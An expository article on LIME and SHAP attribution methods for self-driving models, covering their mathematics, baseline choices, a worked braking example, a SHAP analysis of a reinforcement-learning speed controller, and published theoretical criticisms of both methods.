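# LIME and SHAP for driving models: how the two methods work, how stable and costly they are, whether combining them helps, and what people learn from them

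## How LIME and SHAP explain one output of a driving model

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. Each takes one input, such as a camera frame, and gives every part of it a number for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory. Both methods work on almost any model, and both spread quickly. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited the LIME paper by January 2025.

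A feature is one input, or one group of inputs, that an explanation scores, such as the car's current speed, a nearby vehicle, or a patch of an image. An attribution is the number that a method gives a feature for its part in one output. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, meaning they work on a finished model without changing it. Knab and colleagues contrast them with models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees.

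Most self-driving software splits its work into stages. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) organises its review around perception, prediction and planning, and control. A perception model takes in camera images or laser scans and outputs detections, typically boxes around objects, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. A prediction model takes in road users' recent positions, often with a map of the lanes, and outputs their likely paths over the next few seconds. A planner chooses the car's path, and a controller turns that path into steering and acceleration. Some developers replace all these stages with an end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into a driving command.

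LIME and SHAP explain a single number, such as an acceleration. A detector produces many scores, so the user has to pick one, for example the score for "pedestrian" in a particular box. The choice is less obvious for a predicted path. The user could explain the predicted position three seconds ahead, or the distance between the predicted path and the one the vehicle actually took. These choices would give different attributions for the same model.

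### Fitting a simple model around one input: LIME

Suppose a network receives a camera frame and outputs a 0.9 probability that the car should brake. LIME explains this output without examining the network's internal workings. It alters the frame many times, records how the output changes, and summarises those changes in a model that a person can read.

The user first chooses the features, which need not be the network's own inputs. A camera frame may hold a million pixel values, and nobody could interpret an attribution for each one, so LIME usually groups an image's pixels into a few dozen patches. Ribeiro and colleagues write the original input as $x$ and its simplified version as $x'$, a row of ones with one entry per feature.

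LIME then makes copies of the input with some of the features switched off. A row $z'$ of ones and zeros describes each copy, where 1 means that the feature is unchanged and 0 means that it is replaced. LIME converts each row into a complete input $z$ that the network can process. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives the example of a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into four square patches. The row (0, 1, 1, 0) represents the image with the top left and bottom right patches blacked out. The network processes all the copies, and LIME stores the outputs $f(z)$.

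Copies that resemble the original should count for more, because the aim is to describe how the network behaves near this one frame. LIME therefore gives each copy a weight,

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance between the copy and the original. The weight is 1 for an unaltered copy and falls towards 0 with distance. The number $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and it sets how fast the weight falls.

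What remains is to fit a linear model $g(z')=w_0+w_1z'_1+w_2z'_2+\dots$ to the stored outputs. LIME chooses the model that solves

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,\,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $G$ is the set of candidate models, $\mathcal L$ is the weighted squared error and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, so an explanation can include at most $K$ features. Solving this problem directly is intractable, so they approximate it. A lasso regression, which pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, picks the $K$ features. Least squares then sets their coefficients, which are the attributions. A value of 0.4 for a patch containing a cyclist means that, among frames similar to this one, the output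 is about 0.4 higher when the patch is shown than when it is hidden.

The linear model may describe the network poorly. Its error on the stored copies gives an estimate of fidelity, meaning how well the explanation matches what the network does, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that estimate. They name two causes of low fidelity. First, the network's output may be strongly non-linear even close to the original frame, in which case no linear model will fit it. Second, the chosen features may be unable to express some behaviour. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of any one patch cannot explain the label. A driving network that slows the car at dusk because the whole frame is dark would pose the same difficulty.

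### Superpixels and the kernel width

The patches that LIME uses for images are superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the standard LIME software handles them by default. An algorithm called quickshift forms the superpixels from the colours and positions of the pixels. The software then makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, it turns each superpixel "off" with probability 1/2 by filling it with its own average colour, where the original LIME paper used grey. It then fits the linear model by ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly and, unlike the lasso, sets none of them to zero.

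These defaults look like housekeeping, but they shape the attributions. The fill colour is a good case. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the model is itself linear in the pixels, a superpixel's attribution is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's real value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its replacement. A patch of evenly grey asphalt hardly differs from its own average colour. Its attribution will be close to zero however strongly the output depends on the road surface.

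The borders of the superpixels also matter, because quickshift groups pixels by colour, without information about objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which describes a tool for drawing superpixels by hand, calls the automatic division unacceptable when one object partly covers another or when the image is noisy. Such cases are common in street scenes. A pedestrian in a dark coat who steps out from behind a dark van may end up in the same superpixel as the van, and no later step of the method can separate the two.

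In principle, the kernel width sets how local the explanation is. The default software measures distance by the angle between the row of ones and the altered row, and uses a width of 0.25. With these defaults, a copy's weight depends only on the share of superpixels that are off. The weight is about 0.98 when a tenth are off, 0.50 when half are off, and 0.02 when nine tenths are off.

In practice, the coin flips make the weighting largely ineffective. Garreau and Mardaoui found about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. With 60 coins, nearly every copy loses between 20 and 40 superpixels, and the chance that a copy keeps at least 54 is about one in twenty billion. A run of 1,000 copies will therefore contain none that is close to the original. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) makes the more general criticism that the familiar picture of LIME, with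 samples both near the input and far from it, is true of images only when there are very few superpixels. It adds that if a network can recognise nothing in half-erased images, its outputs on the copies will be almost uniform, leaving the regression hardly any variation to explain. The procedure in the original paper was less exposed to this problem because Ribeiro and colleagues first drew at random how many features to keep, which produces lightly altered copies as well as heavily altered ones.

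When the kernel is very wide, all copies count equally, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a superpixel's attribution amounts to the average output over copies that show the superpixel, minus the average over copies that hide it. They apply it to a detector that outputs 1 when every part of a certain shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets an attribution of 1. If it stretches over $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. With three superpixels, each gets about 1/4, so the attributions add up to about 3/4, although the detector's output went from 0 to 1. LIME does not require the attributions to add up to this change. The copies are also random, so the coefficients vary somewhat from one run to the next.

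### The Shapley value

SHAP builds on a question Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 about how the members of a group should divide what they have earned together, when some combinations of members earn more than others. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the problem with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Let $v(S)$ be the profit when the set $S$ of employees comes to work. For a model, the features take the place of the employees, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

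With $N$ as the set of all features and $M$ as their number, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. If the features join one by one in a random order, the fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when it joins, taken over all possible orders.

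Many other averages are conceivable. The case for this one rests on four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state for games in which the empty set earns nothing:

- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of the others get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
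- Additivity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the two.

Shapley proved that only his formula meets all four axioms. Consider an all-or-nothing game, whose value is 1 if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside $T$. Symmetry and efficiency together give each member of $T$ an equal share, which is 1 divided by the size of $T$. Every game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, so additivity determines the Shapley values for every game. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector is an all-or-nothing game. If its shape covers three superpixels, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, compared with 1/4 from LIME with a wide kernel.

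Lundberg and Lee argued for the same formula from a different set of properties. Local accuracy requires the attributions, plus a starting value, to add up to the model's output. Missingness gives zero to features that are absent from the input. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. They claimed that these properties imply symmetry, which means that interchangeable features get equal credit. In a bachelor's thesis that supplies full proofs for the SHAP paper, van Batenburg disproves this with a counterexample that assigns credit in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. Take a model that outputs 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The fixed order gives one feature 2 and the other 1, although they are interchangeable, and it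 still satisfies the three properties. The error does not affect the SHAP formula, which treats interchangeable features alike, but it means that SHAP users are assuming equal treatment. This assumption matters most in cases such as two simultaneous reasons to brake, where it determines the whole answer.

### What "absent" means

A driving network needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose what stands in for an absent feature. This stand-in is called the baseline. Chen and colleagues compare the main options.

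A fixed baseline takes the values of all absent features from a single reference input $x^b$, so that

$$v(S)=f\bigl(x_S,\;x^b_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. For an image the reference might be a black or a grey frame. This is cheap and easy to state, but the choice of reference can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary with a linear model that has a person's sex among its inputs and an all-zero baseline. If the programmer codes male as 0, a man's sex gets an attribution of zero. If the programmer codes male as 1, the same man gets −10 from an equivalent model. Driving data invite worse mistakes, because zeros there are often extreme values. A gap of zero metres to the car ahead is a collision. In images, a pixel that happens to match the baseline can receive no credit at all, so a black baseline will undervalue a black car.

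Marginal sampling replaces the single reference with many. It fills the absent features with values from recorded inputs, without regard to the features that are present, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,\;X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Each resulting Shapley value is the average of the values obtained by using each recorded input as a fixed baseline. However, the mixtures may be impossible. For example, one can combine a motorway speed from the present input with a two-metre gap from a recording of a car park, so the network has to process a scene unlike any in its training data.

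Conditional sampling avoids such scenes by filling the gaps only with values that fit the features that are present:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\;\big|\;X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Conditional sampling is much harder to carry out. Few recordings match the present features exactly, and fewer match as more features are fixed, so in practice one has to train another model to supply the missing values or the expected output. Conditional sampling also changes what the attributions describe. Suppose a speed controller receives the gap to the car ahead and the state of that car's brake lights, but its output depends only on the gap. Marginal sampling gives the brake lights an attribution of exactly zero, while conditional sampling generally gives them some of the attribution, because lit brake lights make small gaps more likely and so shift the expected output. Chen and colleagues cite a real mortality model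 that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer marginal or conditional values, and Sarpong and Commey report both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and recommended marginal values for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing with risk management in mind, objected that marginal values rest on outputs for inputs that never occur. The two kinds coincide when the features are statistically independent, but driving features seldom are. Speed, gap and traffic density, for example, all vary together. Chen and colleagues match each kind to a purpose. Marginal values show which inputs the model's formula uses, which an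 engineer needs to know when looking for a fault. Conditional values show which information the output depends on, including information that reaches the model through another feature. The first purpose seems more common for driving models, and the main SHAP software also uses marginal sampling by default.

LIME requires the same choice, though it is less visible in the software. For images, the baseline is the fill colour. The default for tables of numbers is described in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies many explanation methods by how they remove features. LIME divides each continuous feature into ranges and replaces an absent value with a random one from a different range. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, LIME replaces an absent speed with one from a range that does not include 50. The replacement therefore still depends on the original value, and *Explaining by Removing*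 concludes that LIME does not fully remove features from tabular models.

### Shapley values from a regression: KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula needs the output for every possible set of features, $2^M$ of them. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's way round this was to show that LIME's own machinery can produce Shapley values if one changes the settings. Their method, KernelSHAP, uses the same rows of ones and zeros, the same squared error and the same kind of linear model. It drops the complexity penalty $\Omega$ and replaces LIME's kernel with

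$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\;|z'|\;(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that a copy keeps. With four features, each copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and each copy that keeps two gets 1/8. A LIME kernel that halves with every removal would give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to copies with one, two and three features removed. LIME's weights slope down from the original input. KernelSHAP's weights are high at both ends and low in the middle, so a nearly empty scene counts as much as a nearly complete one.

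For the empty set and the complete input, the formula divides by zero and the weight becomes infinite. An infinite weight in a regression acts as a constraint, so the linear model must reproduce the outputs for these two cases exactly. The attributions must then add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is what the efficiency axiom requires.

The mathematics behind LIME and SHAP predates both methods, and *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) traces it to a 1988 result by Charnes and colleagues, who obtained the Shapley value from a weighted regression. Hammer and Holzman had studied the version with equal weights and no constraint, which yields the Banzhaf value, where every set of the other features counts the same. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes more generally that different weightings of this regression lead to different recognisable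 values. LIME and KernelSHAP can therefore be seen as similar methods that differ in a weighting function. Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's weighting as a heuristic and point out that it sacrifices local accuracy or consistency. This objection is decisive only for someone who wants those properties, and a user interested in behaviour near the present scene has a reason to weight nearby scenes more.

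Solving the KernelSHAP regression exactly would still require the model's output for every set of features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of the sets, as does its improved variant LeverageSHAP, so KernelSHAP's attributions are estimates with some random error. The paper also describes the more recent PolySHAP, which fits a polynomial instead of a linear model and can still recover Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, a separate algorithm, TreeSHAP, can calculate the values without sampling. "SHAP" now refers to a family of methods, so two driving studies that both report SHAP values may have used different algorithms and baselines.

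### One braking decision, explained both ways

An example simple enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ. A driving model outputs 1 (brake) if the car ahead brakes or the light is red, and 0 otherwise. These two conditions are the features. Both are true in the scene being explained, and both are false in the baseline scene.

Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If the car ahead is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the red light then adds nothing. If the red light is added first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging 1 and 0 gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

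KernelSHAP also gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. Its constraints fix the starting value at 0 and make the two attributions add up to 1. The two copies with one feature removed have equal weights and both have output 1, so the best fit under the constraints splits the total equally.

For LIME, let the weight halve with each removed feature: 1 for the original scene, 1/2 for each scene with one feature removed and 1/4 for the scene with both removed. This corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if the squared distance is the number of removed features. Let LIME use all four scenes once, with no penalty and no limit on the number of features. The features play identical roles, so they share one coefficient $w$, and the fit has to minimise

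$$(1-w_0-2w)^2+(1-w_0-w)^2+\tfrac14\,w_0^2 .$$

The middle term stands for the two scenes with one feature removed, each with weight 1/2. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2-\tfrac94w_0-3w=0$ and $3-3w_0-5w=0$, so the starting value is $w_0=4/9$ and each feature gets $w=1/3$.

| Car ahead brakes | Light is red | Model's output | LIME weight | LIME's linear model | SHAP's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
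| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 10/9 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 1/2 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 1/2 |
| no | no | 0 | 1/4 | 4/9 | 0 |

No linear model can reproduce an "or" exactly, so both methods' models are wrong for some scenes. SHAP's is exact for the full scene and the empty one but off by 1/2 for the other two. LIME's has some error for all four. Under LIME's own weighting, the total squared error is 1/9 for its linear model and 1/4 for SHAP's. However, LIME's attributions add up to only 2/3, while SHAP's add up to 1, the change in the true output from the empty scene to the full one. LIME's linear model also gives 10/9 for the full scene, where the true output is 1.

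Both attributions are averages of the same quantity, the change in output when the red light joins the scene. That change is 1 if the car ahead is not braking and 0 if it is. The attribution therefore equals the chance that the car ahead is not braking, and the methods imply different chances. Under LIME's weights, scenes in which the car ahead brakes carry two thirds of the total weight, which leaves 1/3. Chen and colleagues describe the Shapley value as an average over every possible chance $q$ of including the other features, from 0 to 1. Here that gives

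$$\int_0^1(1-q)\,dq=\tfrac12 .$$

LIME's regression also produces a value known from game theory when its weights shrink by a constant factor for each removed feature. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) calls this a weighted Banzhaf value, in which each of the other features is present with the same fixed probability.

LIME's 1/3 therefore depends on the kernel width as much as on the braking rule. If each removal multiplies the weight by $r$, the attribution is $r/(1+r)$. Equal weights ($r=1$) give 1/2, a narrow kernel with $r=1/10$ gives 1/11, and the attribution approaches zero as the kernel narrows further. Zero is correct for a strictly local question, because removing only the red light changes nothing while the car ahead is still braking. It would be a poor answer for someone who wants to account for the braking as a whole, because it gives no reason for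 the car braking hard.

SHAP divides the entire difference in output between the actual scene and the baseline among the input features, while LIME describes how the output responds to changes near the actual scene, with the kernel width setting how near. Neither method's number is a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have done with a different input. In this example, the car would still have braked if the light had been green, but that can't be inferred from either 1/2 or 1/3.

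SHAP's result also depends on a setting, the baseline against which it compares the output. If the baseline is a scene in which the light is already red, the baseline and actual outputs are both 1, so there is no difference to divide and both features get zero. With marginal sampling from recordings in which half of all moments contain at least one of the two reasons to brake, the average output is 1/2 and each feature gets 1/4, even though the rule and the scene are the same. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case with a product of two inputs and call it disagreement without error. They also cite a large comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. For a driving model, that would often mean two methods ranking the same vehicles and signals in noticeably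 different orders of importance.

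## A learned speed controller: what seven SHAP values say and leave out

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) uses SHAP to explain a neural network that controls a car's speed. The network has seven inputs that a driver would recognise and one output, the acceleration. Few driving models suit SHAP better, because nobody has to group pixels into features or choose among many outputs.

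The network was trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent, here the program that drives the car, chooses an action at each time step and receives a number called the reward. The agent gradually adjusts its choices to maximize its total future reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation.

The agent trained in LongiControl, a simulator of a car on a single-lane road where the speed limit changes at random points. The agent's inputs are the car's speed, the acceleration one time step earlier, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. It receives information about limits up to 150 metres ahead. Its action is a number between −1, the hardest braking available at that moment, and 1, the strongest acceleration. The reward consists of four penalties, for driving slowly, using energy, changing the acceleration abruptly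 and speeding.

The training algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), uses two networks. The actor outputs an action, and the critic estimates the total future reward that will follow from it. Training shifts the actor's output towards actions with higher estimates.

Liessner and colleagues trained the agent, recorded its inputs and actions as it drove a new route, computed SHAP values for each recorded moment, and charted the results. After training they used only the actor. They did not test it on random inputs, because these might contain combinations of values the agent had never encountered. They approximated the SHAP values by passing contributions backwards through the network's layers instead of using KernelSHAP's regression.

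The chart stacks nine graphs above a shared axis, the distance along the route. Seven of them plot one input each, and the colour of the line shows that input's SHAP value. The line is red where the input raises the action, blue where it lowers it and grey where it has little effect.

### One moment and a whole drive

At 270 metres the car has just entered a stretch with a limit of 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), and the agent accelerates as hard as it can. The base rate, which is the network's output when all its inputs are unknown, is 0.08. The seven SHAP values add up to the difference between that base rate and the agent's action of about 1.0. The current speed limit has by far the largest value, +1.45, so the other six inputs must together lower the action by roughly 0.5. The distance to the limit after next has the least effect. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent is accelerating fully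 mainly because the limit is high.

The high limit's Shapley value of +1.45 is its average effect on the action over many sets of known inputs, some of which call for braking. The action cannot exceed 1, so if the value were exact, the average action before the limit joined the set would have to be −0.45 or lower. No input could raise the action by 1.45 from the base rate, so it would be wrong to read the value as "the high limit added 1.45 to what the car would have done." The value also doesn't show what the agent would do under a limit of 100 km/h. It might accelerate less or still accelerate at full strength.

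Over the whole drive, the colours mostly match common sense. Low speeds raise the action and high speeds lower it. Around 300 metres, the short distance to a lower speed limit reduces the action. An agent that was already accelerating tends to continue, which fits the penalty on abrupt changes. An engineer can compare these effects with what a sensible driver would do. As an example of a warning sign, Liessner and colleagues describe an agent that accelerated more when the car was already going very fast.

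An input's line can be grey simply because the input never changed during the drive. Both inputs that describe the next-but-one limit are mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues infer that they matter less to the agent. But this route never had two changes of limit within 150 metres, so the distance to the next-but-one limit stayed at 150 metres throughout. The SHAP calculation drew on the states from that same drive, so the baseline presumably contained the same constant. SHAP would then replace 150 with 150 and give the input a value of zero, however strongly the network would react to other distances. Testing whether the agent responds to this input would require a route with closely spaced limits.

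The paper includes no test with users. Its positive verdict rests on the researchers' own judgement that the contributions make sense to someone who knows about driving. They also knew the reward function, which makes it easier to find a plausible story. The paper has no evidence on whether the chart would help an engineer find a fault sooner.

A later robotics experiment better shows how such a discovery might begin. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained a small wheeled robot in simulation to reach a goal using 180 laser distance readings. Many SHAP values were sensible; for example, a column on the left pushed the robot to steer right. But distant walls also received large and seemingly random values. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the policy had memorised the only map it trained on. The SHAP values could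 not confirm this, but they gave a reason to test it by moving the walls.

### Three braking rules with the same SHAP values

SHAP values don't show how the inputs work together, even when the values are exact and the baseline is sensible. In the earlier braking example, the model braked if the car ahead braked or the light was red. Both were true in the scene and false in the baseline. With the same scene and baseline, the model could instead follow an AND rule, braking only if both signals are present, or an average rule, in which each signal contributes half of the braking.

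Let $s$ be the output when only one of the two signals is present. It is 1 for OR, 0 for AND and 1/2 for the average. A signal adds $s$ if it joins first and $1-s$ if it joins second, so its Shapley value is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(s-0)+(1-s)\bigr]=\tfrac12 .$$

The $s$ cancels, so every rule that treats the two signals alike and goes from 0 with neither to 1 with both gives each signal 1/2. But someone needs to know $s$ to predict what happens when the light turns green.

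| Braking rule | SHAP value of each signal | LIME coefficient of each signal | Braking if the light were not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal (OR) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both signals (AND) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The LIME column uses the same weights as before, which halve with each removed signal. Under those weights the other signal is present two thirds of the time, so the coefficient is $\tfrac13 s+\tfrac23(1-s)=(2-s)/3$. LIME separates the three rules because it gives more weight to scenes close to the actual one. As the kernel narrows, its coefficients approach 0, 1 and 1/2, which are the drops in braking when the red light is removed.

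LIME's coefficients do not identify the rule either. A model that brakes at 1/3 with no signals and adds 1/3 for each signal also outputs 1 in this scene, and LIME gives each signal 1/3, as it does for OR. But without the red light, this model would brake at 2/3, while the OR rule would still brake fully. A user could tell the two apart by checking the weighted error of LIME's fit, which is zero for the additive model and 1/9 for OR.

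The same gap exists for the speed controller, which has seven inputs. The surest way to learn what the agent would do under a lower speed limit is to change that input and run the network again.

### What the formal criticisms prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who has only the attribution and wants to know how the model responds to a small change in one feature, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete, which is equivalent to the efficiency axiom, and linear. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions.

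The theorem rests on two assumptions. The feature must be continuous, with baseline values outside the small range that interests the user. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then every way of drawing a conclusion from the attribution satisfies

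$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. A coin toss gives 1/2 for both, and no way of using the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

A controller with speed as its only input shows why. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the baseline is fixed at 15 m/s. The SHAP value is the controller's output at 25 minus its output at 15, say −0.5. Two controllers with the same outputs at those two speeds get the same SHAP value, even if one eases off further as the speed rises past 25 and the other accelerates. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the present input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

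This worst-case result does not show that the attributions for a particular trained controller are misleading, and someone who knows more about the controller may be able to rule out the awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of small changes in a feature. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. Their version of LIME added small random noise to the inputs, so its samples were near the original, unlike those of the default image software.

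They recommend querying the model directly instead. In their example, the model's output changes no faster than its inputs. Testing whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 evaluations, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. By their formula, testing a single feature takes only five evaluations for a similar rate. The speed controller's actor network is small enough to run either number of evaluations easily.

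Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, also object that Shapley values can give credit to features that play no part in the decision. They work with yes-or-no features and a baseline in which all combinations are equally likely. For a given decision, they look for sets of features that guarantee it but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

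Their three-feature example can be restated for a junction. A car in the turning lane brakes when the turn arrow is red, and a car in any other lane brakes when the main light is red. Suppose the car is in the turning lane, the arrow is not red and the main light is red. The car does not brake, and the main light is irrelevant because the lane and the arrow alone determine this result. The Shapley values are −1/4 for the lane, −3/8 for the arrow and +1/8 for the main light. They add up, as they should, to −1/2, the difference between not braking and the average braking of 1/2, but the main light has a nonzero value even though it is irrelevant.

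Huang and Marques-Silva also found cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, or a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof of misleading rankings to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. These results show that such functions exist, but not how often a trained driving model behaves like one. In Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments, the rankings from the SHAP software almost never matched those from exact Shapley values.

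In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue, mainly from examples, that both marginal and conditional sampling have problems. Marginal sampling produces impossible inputs, which can also be exploited to deceive. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but look fair in KernelSHAP explanations.

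With conditional sampling, attributions depend on how many features carry the same information. If the AND rule gets a second sensor that reports the same red light, and either sensor's reading reveals the other's, Kumar and colleagues' formulas raise the share of the car ahead from 1/2 to 2/3 and give each sensor 1/6. The red light's total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the car drives exactly as before.

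Liessner and colleagues' test route contained such a duplicate, because the simulator set the next-but-one speed limit equal to the next one whenever only one change of limit lay ahead. A network can get this information from either input, and which one it relies on may differ between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. This is a reason not to read much into the ranking of the speed controller's two future limits.

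### Interactions, other games and narrower claims

None of this contradicts Shapley's theorem. The dispute is over what people may infer from his values. One reply is to report more numbers. An interaction index measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other features, the difference is

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

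and the Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets $S$. With only two signals there is nothing to average, and the index is $1-2s$. It equals −1 for OR, because each signal makes the other redundant, +1 for AND, because each needs the other, and 0 for the average. The three rules that looked identical are now distinct.

Seven inputs form 21 pairs, which still fit in a readable table. But pairs miss effects that need three or more features together, and a full account requires 128 numbers, one for each combination of present and absent inputs. Interaction indices also don't solve the problem shown by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the two controllers that agreed at 15 and 25 m/s had only one input and so had no interactions.

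Another reply is to change the game to which Shapley's formula is applied. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the misleading values to sets of features that should not count at all. In the junction example, the problem disappears if the scene is compared only with others in which the car is in the turning lane. The main light then gets zero and the arrow gets the whole −1/2. These values explain why the car did not brake given its lane, which may well be what the engineer wanted to know. The original values covered all lanes, and the main light does matter in the others. Huang and Marques-Silva's example therefore seems to reflect a mismatch between two meanings of importance more than an error in the calculation.

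One can also restrict the order in which features join. Frye and colleagues do this with asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry axiom and let causes join before their effects. If the car ahead is braking because the light is red, the light joins first. Under OR the light gets all the credit, under AND the car ahead does, and under the average rule they share it equally. The method separates the three rules, but only for someone who knows the causal order. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

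The most defensible reply is to claim less for SHAP values. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) defend using Shapley values to explain learned agents, but say that the values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor an agent's internal reasoning. They treat a pattern in the attributions as a hypothesis that must be tested separately. Read this way, Liessner and colleagues' chart suggests what to test in the simulator. None of the theorems above rules out this use, but most of the evidence would have to come from the tests.

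### Rewards that come later

A speed controller raises a further difficulty because it is trained to maximize reward over a whole drive. Liessner and colleagues multiply future rewards by 0.995 for each time step, so a penalty 138 steps away still has half its weight. When the agent slows down before a lower speed limit, the benefit may come much later. The SHAP values explain the acceleration at one time step and contain no term for that benefit.

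Suppose that the distance to a lower speed limit has a SHAP value of −0.4, meaning that the agent is accelerating less because of the approaching limit. The value would be the same whether easing off saves energy, avoids a sudden change in acceleration, prevents a speeding penalty or brings no advantage.

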